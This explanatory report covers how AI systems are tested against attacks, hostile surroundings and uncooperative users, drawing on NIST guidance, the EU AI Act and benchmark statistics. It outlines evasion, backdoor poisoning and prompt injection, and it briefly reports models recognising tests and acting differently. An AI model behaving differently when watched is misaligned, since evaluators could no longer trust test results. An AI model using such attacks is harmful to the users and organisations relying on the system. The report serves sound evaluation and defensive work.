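# Evaluating AI systems under adversarial, physically hostile and uncooperative conditions

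## What AI risk frameworks ask evaluators to measure

Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the work of gathering evidence on how an AI system behaves. Testing produces results, and evaluation assesses their significance. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its purpose. Most of this work assumes conditions of expected use, meaning the inputs, users and surroundings that the developer or deploying organisation anticipates. A system that does well under those conditions can still fail under others.

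Three kinds of condition cause particular trouble. An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen or altered to make the system fail, such as a word that a spammer misspells to get past an email filter. Physically hostile conditions degrade or deceive sensors and hardware. Fog on a car's parking camera does this naturally, and people can do it deliberately with jammers or camouflage. An uncooperative user does not use the system as its designers expected. For example, a caller who answers every question from an automated phone line with "operator" is not attacking the system, but gives it no information about the reason for the call. These kinds can overlap. For example, a driver who smears mud on a number plate to cheat a toll camera fits all three.

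The best-known guidance on what to measure is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is voluntary, covers every sector and has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets up policies and responsibilities. Under Map, it establishes what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it analyses, tests and monitors the risks it has mapped. Under Manage, it decides what to do about them, including whether to deploy the system at all. Each function is divided into numbered outcomes, such as MEASURE 2.3.

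Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) continues throughout a system's life. Evaluators check assumptions about the intended setting during design, validate the model while it is being built, and test it within the larger system at deployment. Once the system is in operation, they monitor it and track incidents. NIST says that, ideally, the people who verify and validate a system should be different from those who test and evaluate it.

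Two features of the framework limit what anyone can conclude from the statement that an organisation "follows" it. NIST prescribes no risk tolerance, so the framework contains no pass mark. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the online edition of the framework's central part, also lets organisations choose among the outcomes, so one organisation may do thorough work on accuracy and none on attacks.

### Where accuracy sits and where attacks sit

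NIST defines accuracy as the closeness of results to the true values, or to values accepted as true. For a classifier, a system that sorts inputs into categories, this is usually the share of inputs it classifies correctly. NIST says evaluators should always pair accuracy measurements with realistic test sets that are "representative of conditions of expected use". Its definition of reliability refers to the same conditions.

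This is sound advice for estimating how often a system errs in ordinary service, but the estimate holds only while the mix of inputs stays roughly the same. Suppose an email filter sorts 9,900 of 10,000 test messages correctly, an accuracy of 99%. A spammer then finds one spelling that the filter misses and sends that message to a million addresses. The filter's accuracy on the test set is still 99%, but that figure is useless to the million recipients, because the test set contained each kind of message in roughly the same proportion as ordinary mail, and the spammer has changed those proportions.

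NIST covers attacks under another heading of the framework, "secure and resilient". It lists adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors), data poisoning (tampering with training data) and the theft of models or training data. For methods, it refers readers to its Cybersecurity Framework and its older Risk Management Framework for information systems, but an appendix to the same document states that existing guidance does not comprehensively address evasion, model extraction and other attacks specific to machine learning.

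The NIST framework addresses hostile conditions in its discussions of robustness and security. It defines robustness, which it covers in the same section as accuracy, as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance in a variety of circumstances, including uses that nobody initially anticipated. A robust system should also limit harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. The passage on security links resilience to robustness and includes adversarial use, abuse and misuse. NIST states what an accuracy test set should represent, but does not specify which circumstances a robustness claim must cover or how severe they should be.

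Physically hostile conditions fit this scheme fairly well, since resilience covers unexpected changes in a system's environment. Uncooperative users fit badly because, although resilience covers people who abuse a system, someone who is merely impatient or gives half an answer is neither an attacker nor a change in the environment. Such users fit most naturally under MAP 1.1, where an organisation documents its types of users and its assumptions about how they will use the system.

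There are good reasons to test accuracy and resistance to attack separately, but the conclusions should draw on both. Accuracy under expected use is a frequency that evaluators can estimate by sampling. The outcome of an attack depends on the attacker's skill, knowledge and budget, which a random sample of ordinary inputs does not capture. An average of the two results would not describe any user's situation. Security testing also takes different skills. Whoever decides on deployment still needs both results, and a buyer who sees only the accuracy figure may take it to cover more than it does. NIST warns that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings.

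### What the Measure outcomes require

The AI RMF Playbook, a voluntary companion to the framework, suggests actions for each outcome. Its measurement section, NIST's *Measure*, shows in more detail where the guidance covers hostile conditions and where it omits them.

MEASURE 2.3 concerns performance in conditions similar to those of deployment. The Playbook cautions that tests based solely on data sets can predict effects only from "an approximation of expected AI use". It suggests that organisations test in "non-optimized conditions", work with human-factors specialists to turn features of the real setting into test scenarios, and record how the test setting differs from the place of deployment. Following these suggestions could mean testing with bad lighting and hurried users. Adversarial testing appears only as an example, alongside stress testing, in a question that organisations can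 document about what testing, "if any", they have done to find errors and limitations. An organisation that has done none can still answer the question truthfully.

The same question comes up under MEASURE 2.5, on validity and reliability, where the organisation must also document how far its results generalise beyond the conditions in which it developed the system. The Playbook in effect advises the organisation to define an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it claims the system works. Evaluators define the operating conditions, measure robustness, and test scenarios that differ from the operational environment. The organisation decides in advance how to respond to alerts, for instance with human review or a warning to people who rely on the output. Once the system is running, the organisation logs attempts to use it outside its valid range.

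Such an envelope works for conditions that someone can list and measure, such as light levels, image resolution or language. It works much less well against an adversary. The spammer's misspelled message has a normal length, format and sender address, so it lies inside the envelope on every dimension the organisation thought to write down, and logging out-of-range inputs will not catch it.

Under MEASURE 2.6, evaluators assess whether a system fails safely rather than how well it performs, particularly when it operates beyond its "knowledge limits". The organisation must also show that the remaining risk is within its own tolerance. The Playbook recommends stress tests under likely scenarios and beyond known limitations, tests that recreate the conditions of past incidents and near-misses, and chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately disrupt a system to see how it responds. The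 organisation then records the range of conditions in which the system has failed safely. This record is probably the most useful result for physically hostile conditions. No camera sees well through thick enough fog, so it would be pointless to demand unchanged accuracy there, but an evaluator can still test whether the system detects that its images are unusable and then stops or hands over to a person.

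The Playbook suggests adversarial testing as an action only under MEASURE 2.7, on security and resilience; elsewhere it raises such testing only as a documentation question. It recommends red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, and proposes measures such as the rate of anomalous events, the time a system spends out of service and the "time-to-bypass", which is how long an attacker needs to get round a defence. None of these measures accuracy, but the Playbook also suggests that organisations use red-team exercises to look for mismatches between claimed and actual performance. For the invented filter, that would mean comparing the red team's results with the 99% and rewording the claim if the two do not agree. The people who produced the 99% could easily miss this suggestion, because they were working under 2.3 and 2.5 and may never open the part on security.

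MEASURE 2.4 covers monitoring in production, which NIST has since addressed in a separate report. The Playbook gives drift as the reason for monitoring, meaning a change over time in a system's inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. It suggests that organisations compare live performance with pre-deployment results, run statistical tests for shifts in inputs and outputs, set alerts, and check outputs against correct answers as these become available. These methods suit an environment that changes without regard to the monitor, but none of the suggested actions under 2.4 deals with a person trying to stay below the alert threshold. Relying on correct answers is also a weakness because a successful deception may never produce one, as when a spam message that gets through and goes unreported is recorded as legitimate.

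Few organisations can test everything, so under MEASURE 1.1 evaluators start with the most significant risks and document those that they will not or cannot measure. The Playbook adds that they should justify each omission. A short note is enough, and readers would often learn more from it than from a more precise figure. For the invented filter, the team could write in one sentence that the 99% comes from ordinary mail, that it ran no tests with deliberately altered spellings because it had no budget for them, and that the figure should not be used to predict performance against a determined spammer.

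But the safeguard depends on the earlier Map stage, because MEASURE 1.1 applies to the risks an organisation listed there, and 2.4, 2.6 and 2.7 also refer back to it. If nobody recorded an attacker at that stage, evaluators have no obvious reason to test for one, and the list of unmeasured risks will omit it too. NIST does tell organisations to anticipate risks from uses beyond the intended ones. For the likelihood of each impact, though, MAP 5.1 points mainly to expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and outside feedback, which contain little evidence of new kinds of attack. Organisations may still notice a new attack when they track unanticipated and emergent risks under MEASURE 3.1, but the system may already be in service by then.

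### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, a binding law of 2024, covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, a legal class that includes many systems for hiring, credit and law enforcement. The 2024 text requires providers to design these systems to reach an appropriate level of each and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must also declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

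Like the NIST framework, Article 15 of the EU AI Act separates robustness from cybersecurity. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, including those that arise when people interact with it. Adversarial examples and data poisoning fall under cybersecurity. The Act requires more disclosure than the NIST framework. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must cover known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected level of accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. A provider who knows that a simple trick defeats the system would therefore find it hard to publish the accuracy figure alone. However, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of performance without specifying what that is, just as NIST does not specify a risk tolerance.

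These duties do not apply yet. Most rules for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's proposal to amend the Act. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and was in force by late July 2026. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's analysis of the proposal, lists Article 15 among the obligations with new dates. Obligations for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Verdantix's *The EU AI Act Omnibus* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

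### The revision of the NIST framework

According to a notice above the online edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. None of these deletions affects the framework's separation of accuracy from security.

On 9 December, NIST (2026) announced a draft "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" as the successor to AI RMF 1.0 and invited public comment. SI stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST (2026) had already adopted in a November bulletin about a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Under NIST's numbering rule, a new first digit marks a major revision, although the graphic in the announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Because version 2.0 is still a draft, version 1.0 remains the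 finished text for evaluators to work from. NIST plans to update the Playbook after it revises the framework.

The agency is also preparing a critical infrastructure profile (a profile is a version of the framework for a particular sector or use). *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the plan on 7 April 2026. The profile is intended to emphasise "adversarial robustness in all lifecycle stages", which would make attacks part of design, testing and operation rather than the subject of a separate security review. One example is a plant-monitoring system that engineers have hardened against adversarial input and that operators watch for changes in the environment outside "verified regions of validity". The requirements for this one system therefore cover both attacks and operating conditions. Other examples include robots that combine several kinds of sensor with fail-safe controllers,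 and optimisation systems that degrade gracefully in adverse conditions while alerting a human supervisor. The note contains no test procedures or thresholds, and Sheh and Stanley were still asking infrastructure operators where the existing guidance falls short.

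## How a benchmark accuracy score is produced and what it assumes

Accuracy figures of the kind NIST recommends under MEASURE 2.3 often come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with known answers and a rule for scoring a system's outputs against them. Guidance on running benchmarks is still new. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Other bodies still work from the draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an association of nine countries and the European Union, linked to it in its July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of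 Large Language Models*.

Both documents concern language models, but evaluators follow much the same steps with any system that gives right and wrong answers. In a hypothetical identity-check service, for example, a bank's new customers photograph their passport and then their face with a phone, and the system accepts or rejects each of them. It should accept people whose face matches a genuine passport and reject everyone else.

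### From the objective to the score

Evaluators begin by writing down why they are testing and what they want to measure. The international network advises them to define the capability precisely, state which aspects they excluded and explain why the chosen tasks are relevant. For the invented check, they could measure how often the system is right about ordinary customers, or how well it keeps impostors out of other people's accounts. The bank probably worries more about impostors, but ordinary customers are much easier to recruit for a test. If the company tests only ordinary customers, its result will not measure how well the system stops impostors, however careful the evaluators are.

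Next they choose the test set. The network recommends that they inspect items by hand, check that the difficulty is suitable, and include enough items for a statistically useful result. A benchmark on which all the leading systems score near the top no longer helps anyone choose between them. A system that has seen the test items or their format during training, a problem known as contamination, may score higher than it would on new data. The invented company avoids this by collecting 10,000 fresh attempts from volunteers with their own phones. A few volunteers have picked up a relative's passport by mistake, but none is trying to deceive the system.

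NIST has started a programme that keeps test data secret to avoid contamination. In July, NIST (2026) published a road map for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which outside organisations supply unpublished data sets and developers submit models for NIST to test on them. NIST will publish the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tasks involve quantum dots, genomic data and events in video. Blind testing stops a developer from training on the answers, whether by accident or on purpose. It does not affect which inputs the data's owner collected, and NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

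The evaluators then fix the protocol, the full procedure for putting items to the system and recording its output. The network, following NIST's draft, wants results that are comparable between systems, conditions close to those of real use, and a reasonable cost. These aims can conflict. Using identical prompts makes results easier to compare, but a prompt that suits one language model may suit another badly, so evaluators who want to know the most a model can do may have to adjust the prompt for each one. Realistic conditions can also be hard to achieve because a language model may recognise a test and act differently. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) raises this concern, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that such awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts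 for Claude Mythos 5.2.

The identity check is fairly easy to score because staff know who each volunteer was. For open-ended answers, evaluators often use another language model to grade them, and the network says they should compare the model's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample. Answer keys also contain mistakes. τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), originally had 50 airline tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers found errors in 24 of them. When Rabanser's team kept only the other 26 tasks, accuracy rose significantly for the agents they tested.

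The invented system gives the right answer 9,800 times out of 10,000, so its accuracy is 98%. This score counts every error equally, so turning away a genuine customer whose passport photo is old lowers it as much as letting a thief into an account.

### What the margin of error covers

A score from a sample is uncertain. For the identity check, the standard error is the square root of 0.98 × 0.02 / 10,000, which is 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 0.27 points either way, so the 95% interval is 97.73% to 98.27%.

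Evaluators often fail to specify which quantity that interval applies to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the potential items similar to those in it. If the invented check always gives the same answer to the same pictures, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 98% and needs no interval. The 0.27 points describe the uncertainty about generalised accuracy, because another 10,000 volunteers would have brought different faces and passports.

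This distinction can affect which model a buyer chooses. According to NIST's summary of the report, some pairs of language models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In such a pair, one model did better on the benchmark's questions, but the evaluator cannot conclude that it would do better on similar questions.

Keller's team also tried a more elaborate method, generalised linear mixed models, on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. These regressions estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model. They gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averaging did, but required more assumptions about the data. They also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question, which an average combines. On two sets of tasks, one about reading small tables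 and one about logical fallacies, a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On the table questions, the models were more consistent when they answered the same question again, but differed more from one question to the next. The failures on tables are easier to plan for than failures that come and go on the same question, because an evaluator could, for instance, send that type of question to a person.

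But more careful statistics cannot change which cases count as "similar" in the definition of generalised accuracy. The identity check's interval covers other people like the volunteers, photographing genuine passports in the same sorts of rooms, but not someone holding a stolen passport and wearing a mask of its owner's face, because the population the company sampled included nobody like that.

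The last step is to write a claim that the evidence supports. NIST's draft includes a practice on reporting qualified claims. For the invented identity check, a sound claim would be "98% accurate on 10,000 attempts by volunteers who were not trying to deceive the system, with an interval of 0.27 points for similar users." Shortening this to "98% accurate at verifying identity" omits what a bank most needs to know, which is that nobody in the test was trying to deceive the system.

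### Average and worst-case accuracy

The gap between the volunteers and the masked thief is easier to see in symbols. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the system answers correctly on input $x$, and let $D$ be the distribution of inputs in expected use, which says how common each input is. Accuracy is then an average over $D$:

$$A_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,]$$

Evaluators estimate it by drawing $n$ items from $D$ and dividing the number of correct answers by $n$. Worst-case accuracy is a minimum over a set $S$, which contains the inputs that an attacker may choose:

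$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_{x \in S}\, p(x)$$

The second formula does not contain $D$. How rare an input is among ordinary customers does not matter, because an attacker can submit it as often as the service allows.

A larger sample improves the estimate of the average but does not yield the minimum. Suppose two versions of the identity check behave identically, except that one accepts anybody who wears glasses with a certain printed pattern. If no ordinary customer owns such glasses, the two versions will give the same answers on any sample from $D$, however large, and no calculation based on those answers can reveal which version has the flaw. Even if one customer in a billion owned a pair, a test with 10,000 items would have about one chance in 100,000 of including such a customer, whereas an attacker who knows about the pattern needs only one pair to be accepted.

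Ordinary test results can show that worst-case accuracy is low, since any item the system gets wrong counts against it if an attacker could submit the same thing, but they cannot show that it is high. If $S$ contains every possible picture, worst-case accuracy is not very informative. The invented check already failed on 200 items, so its worst-case accuracy is at or near zero. The figure becomes useful when evaluators restrict $S$ to what a particular attacker wants and can manage, such as images that get an impostor accepted and cost less than $100 to produce. They then have to search that set for failures rather than rely on a random sample, ideally with adaptive attacks, which testers design against the particular system.

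### The identity check with a few attackers

Few services face only the worst possible input. The hypothetical bank has a mix of customers, and a few attackers among them are enough to make its accuracy a poor guide to its losses.

Suppose that one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and that attackers get past the check 60% of the time. The system is then right about 98% of the ordinary users and 40% of the attackers, which gives

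$$0.999 \times 0.98 + 0.001 \times 0.40 = 0.9794.$$

Accuracy has fallen from 98% to 97.94%, a drop well within the original interval of 0.27 points that nobody would notice in practice. Among 10,000 users, the bank would expect about 200 ordinary errors, give or take about 14 by chance, and six successful attacks.

Now let an ordinary error cost one unit, perhaps the price of a phone call to sort out a wrongly rejected customer, and let a successful attack cost 1,000 units. Without attackers the expected cost per user is 0.02. With them it is

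$$0.999 \times 0.02 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 0.60 \times 1{,}000 = 0.62,$$

about 31 times as much. The table adds a case in which word has spread that the check is easy to fool and one user in 100 is an attacker.

| Share of attackers (invented) | Accuracy | Cost of ordinary errors, per user | Cost of attacks, per user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.00% | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97.94% | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
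| 1 in 100 | 97.42% | 0.02 | 6.00 | 6.02 |

The figure of 1,000 is an assumption, but the result does not depend on it much. Even if a successful attack cost only 33 times as much as an ordinary error, attacks would account for half of the total at one attacker in 1,000. The share of attackers matters more, and a company is least likely to know it before launch. That share also depends on the system's weaknesses, because people who commit fraud go where fraud works, but the average-accuracy formula assumes that $D$ stays the same whatever the system does.

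A bigger test would not have helped much. With a million users and reliable records of who was an impostor, the interval would shrink to about 0.03 points, and the evaluators could detect the 0.06-point fall in accuracy. But they would learn only that accuracy was slightly lower than they had thought, which would not lead anyone to stop the service. To see the problem, they need to report the attack success rate separately and specify how much harm each kind of error does.

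### Why the guidance leaves attacks out

The international network's document does not cover the interpretation of results or red-team testing, even where evaluators could automate the testing. NIST's draft is a little broader. Its introduction, as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), says the draft "focuses on using these evaluations to measure model capabilities", but notes that many of the practices also suit other properties such as robustness. The draft says high-stakes risk assessments may focus on worst-case behaviour, and classes measuring it as an emerging practice. It also acknowledges that a statistical analysis may not account for variations in prompt format or task conditions.

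Comparability is another good reason for these limits, besides the different skills that security testing requires. A benchmark is useful largely because different people can run it and get comparable results. The network insists that evaluators apply the same scoring criteria to every system, but a red team's result depends on who was in it and how long they worked. If one team breaks system A in two days and a different team fails to break system B in one, a buyer learns little about which system is safer.

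Attacks also go out of date faster than most test questions. A developer can block every attack in a published collection without fixing the underlying weakness, and the collection then measures little except whether the developer has prepared for those attacks. The network expects automated tests to be among the first that new evaluators run, and suggests combining them with other kinds of tests in a "layered" approach. NIST plans guidelines for further types of evaluation.

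None of this justifies publishing the accuracy figure by itself. Different red teams' results are hard to compare, but the hypothetical bank can learn that impostors succeed 60% of the time without a ranking. Evaluators can also make comparisons fairer by giving each team the same hours and equipment. Because attacks go out of date, evaluators can date each result and repeat the test. A red team's past failure to break the system is weak evidence that it is safe now. Any attack that once worked is still worth checking until somebody has shown that the weakness is gone.

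The Princeton researchers also ask NIST to make reliability a standard objective alongside accuracy, to recommend that evaluators report the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were, and to have claims distinguish between systems that a person supervises and systems that act alone. An agent with 90% accuracy might be a good assistant but unacceptable without supervision. These changes would make the evaluation account for the consequences of errors, which the 98% figure omits. They would not by themselves make it cover adversarial attacks. The comment relies on a study by Rabanser's team that evaluates only natural variation and incidental faults.

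### Scores under harmless variation

That study is still useful to someone preparing for attacks because it shows how much performance can change even without one. The Princeton comment describes more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 models. The later conference version by Rabanser and colleagues covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used the 26 sound tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and file handling. They ran each task five times and also tried five paraphrases of the instructions. In other runs, they injected faults such as failed tool calls with a probability of 20%, or changed the data format.

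Their robustness measure divides accuracy under the changed conditions by the original accuracy, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording the instructions lowered scores more, by amounts that varied considerably between models, though the newest models generally did a little better. An agent might cope with a server error and then fail because a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Many agents also gave different results when nothing had changed. To measure this, the researchers take the share of runs $\hat{p}$ in which an agent succeeds at a task and calculate $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five gets 0.36.

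The researchers used fairly mild faults and format changes and only one agent set-up for each benchmark, so the good results there offer only limited reassurance. A buyer also can't judge from the consistency score whether an agent performs well, because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for the same problem in much simpler tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in all, and put each question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 85.8% by that standard.

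Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a system that is right 99% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only about 85% of the time. The researchers also chose the questions because at least one model had failed on them, so the scores do not estimate how often these models make mistakes in everyday use. The questions were not trivial for people, who got about 91% of the original questions right. The reworded or redrawn versions were not much harder than the originals. For the 12 best models, the share of questions answered correctly on all four attempts differed by at most 4.5 percentage points between the two.

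The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of single tries correctly. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have scored about 70% on the 16-answer standard. It scored 92.4% because most of its errors fell on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the rest came from questions on which its answers varied. When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a question family, it usually failed on only one of the four versions and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. An evaluator who tried only one version from each family would often have missed the failure.

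People are not good at predicting where such failures will occur. Kelly and colleagues compared human and model accuracy across 19 types of task and found a correlation of -0.64, so the models tended to do worse on the types that people found easier. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest for people and the hardest for models. Similarly, NIST found that question writers' difficulty labels on a science benchmark were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 language models. So when evaluators call a change harmless, they are describing its effect on people, which may differ from its effect on a model.

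Different models can share a weakness. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three versions together produced 11 wrong answers in 324 tries, even though the researchers had checked that all four followed the same logic and had a clear answer. Someone who wanted to make these models fail would need to find only that one version and could then reuse it.

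## Describing the hostile conditions to be tested

To find a weakness like that before an attacker does, evaluators have to decide who might look for it, how, and in what surroundings. They should write these decisions down before testing starts, because a team that picks its attacks later can gradually come to favour those its system survives. The specification has separate parts for attackers, surroundings and users because each needs different information.

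### Attackers

The part on attackers is a threat model, a written statement of what an attacker wants and knows, what they can access, and what resources they have. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks (AI 100-2 E2025), supplies much of the vocabulary. It sorts attackers' goals by what they damage. An attack on availability stops other people from using a system, an attack on integrity makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, and an attack on privacy extracts training data or details of the model. For generative systems it adds misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

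An impostor at the invented bank attacks integrity, but the entry under "goal" should name what the thief is after, such as an account from which money can leave. "Make the model misclassify a face" would be a poor entry, because a thief who passes the face comparison gains nothing if staff freeze the account an hour later. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about AI agents in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*. Passing unchecked text from a tool to an agent may look like a minor flaw, but it can end in real harm to the user, which a severity score for the tool alone will miss.

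The next field is the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its design and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can only use the service as a customer would. A grey-box attacker falls in between and might know, for example, which published model a company started from but not how the company adapted it. The entry should also state whether the attacker knows about the defences.

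An attacker's access may include the inputs, the training data, the model's parameters, its source code or, with a generative system, the web pages and documents it will read. It also includes what the system returns. If a service returns a confidence score, an attacker can measure how small changes to a picture affect the score. This gives an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which a change has the most effect, without access to the model's internals. If the service returns only "accept" or "reject", finding an effective change is harder but still possible. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

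The number of attempts therefore matters, and companies can easily undercount it. If the bank allows five tries per applicant, an attacker with 200 stolen identities has 1,000 tries. An attacker may also need very few tries, because they can build a substitute model at home and perfect the attack on it before trying it on the bank.

The budget should include this unseen work. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024) recommends counting the time an attack takes on the attacker's own computer, and the budget should also count labour. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the team in third place needed 608 and submitted first. The winning attack used fewer queries but might not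 be cheaper once the team's time is paid for. The paper also reviewed 88 research papers on such attacks, of which three gave a cost in dollars and none measured human effort.

The last field, ability to adapt, records whether the attacker can change method after a failure. A test that uses a fixed set of forged pictures represents an attacker who cannot adapt.

Three kinds of attack from the taxonomy cover most of what an evaluator will need to consider:

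- **Evasion** alters the input to a finished model so that the model gives the wrong answer. The patterned glasses in the earlier example have a real precedent, since researchers have printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer impersonate someone else to a face recognition system.
- **Poisoning** interferes with training, through the data or the model itself. It can leave a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen pattern appears.
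- **Prompt injection** exploits the way applications join untrusted text to the developer's instructions for a language model. In the direct form the user types the hostile text, and in the indirect form the attacker plants it in a page or file that the model will read.

Vassilev and colleagues' list leaves out conventional cyberattacks on the computers that host a model. It also leaves out unintentional failures, such as those caused by fog or confused customers.

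### Surroundings

The specification defines the operating envelope for the surroundings by giving a range for each factor, and it marks the factors an opponent can set. The ranges below are invented.

| Factor in the identity check | Range to test | Can an opponent set it? |
|---|---|---|
| Light on the face | 10 to 50,000 lux, from a dim room to bright daylight | Yes, with a lamp or a curtain |
| Distance from the camera | 20 to 80 cm | Yes |
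| Angle of the face | Up to 30 degrees from the front | Yes |
| Camera | Every phone model that the app supports | Yes, by choosing the phone |
| Image compression | Files of 100 KB to 4 MB | Partly, by using a slow connection |
| Load on the bank's servers | Up to three times the normal peak | Yes, with enough automated requests |
| Regional network fault | Delays of up to 60 seconds | Rarely, but an opponent can wait for one |

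The last column determines how to test each factor. Evaluators can sample the factors that only nature sets, but for those an opponent sets, they need to look for the worst value or combination of values. Six factors at five levels each give 15,625 combinations, so evaluators usually have to search for the worst case instead of testing every combination. The table should separately mark conditions that an opponent can't create but can wait for, as when a smuggler picks a foggy night to pass a camera.

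Surroundings constrain attackers as well. An altered road sign has to fool a car's camera from different distances and angles and in changing light. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) judge the feasibility of an attack on an image classifier by whether it survives compression, escapes automatic detection and escapes a human inspector. If the bank's app compresses each photograph before sending it, a delicate alteration may not survive the upload. Testers should therefore send their attacks through the real app, because feeding files straight to the model could overstate the danger from delicate alterations and would not test the rest of the service.

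### Users

The part on users lists motives and behaviours separately because one behaviour can have several motives. An applicant with a scarf over the chin may be cold, observing a religious rule or hiding a poor resemblance to the passport photo. Motives range from confusion (photographing the wrong page), haste (moving before the camera focuses) and distrust (covering the passport number with a thumb) to gaming the check (using a beauty filter or retrying until something works) and, at the far end, fraud. Some people are doing someone a favour, like a son who completes his mother's check with her passport and his own face.

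Each entry should also state the result the bank wants. The confused applicant should get help and then pass, while the son should be politely rejected, although he means no harm. Without these notes, testers can't tell whether a rejection counts as an error.

The threat model should also include fraudulent users and specify their budget and number of attempts. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 the identity-check company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks for US state workforce agencies. People trying to claim unemployment benefits wore masks, used deepfakes or presented pictures and videos of somebody else. Federal prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used various wigs to get fake driving licences past the company as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

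### Realistic and worst-case attackers

Most research on attacks uses mathematical methods rather than simple disguises such as wigs, and researchers disagree about which kind of attacker a test should assume. Apruzzese and colleagues, who first published their case for realism in December 2022, argue that actual attackers use simple tactics and that security staff have therefore given low priority to defences against research-style attacks. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained phishing pages that a security company's detector had been unsure about in July 2022 (about 9,000 according to the team's slides, but 4,600 according to Vassilev's team). Most were unlike anything in the training data. Among 100 that did look like deliberate evasion, the phishers had used methods such as cropping, masking or blurring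 images.

They also argue that attackers face whole systems. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get past them all. The verdict is delayed, so a spammer learns little from each try. Yet 78 of the 88 research papers considered only deep learning, which Facebook uses mostly in the bottom layer, which few events reach.

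The phishing evidence is weaker than it looks because the sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about. An attack that made the detector confident that a page was harmless would never have reached the analysts, and some optimisation methods aim to do this. The team wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" on its closing slide about whether real attackers compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cites the lack of any confirmed case as a reason not to pay for expensive defences.

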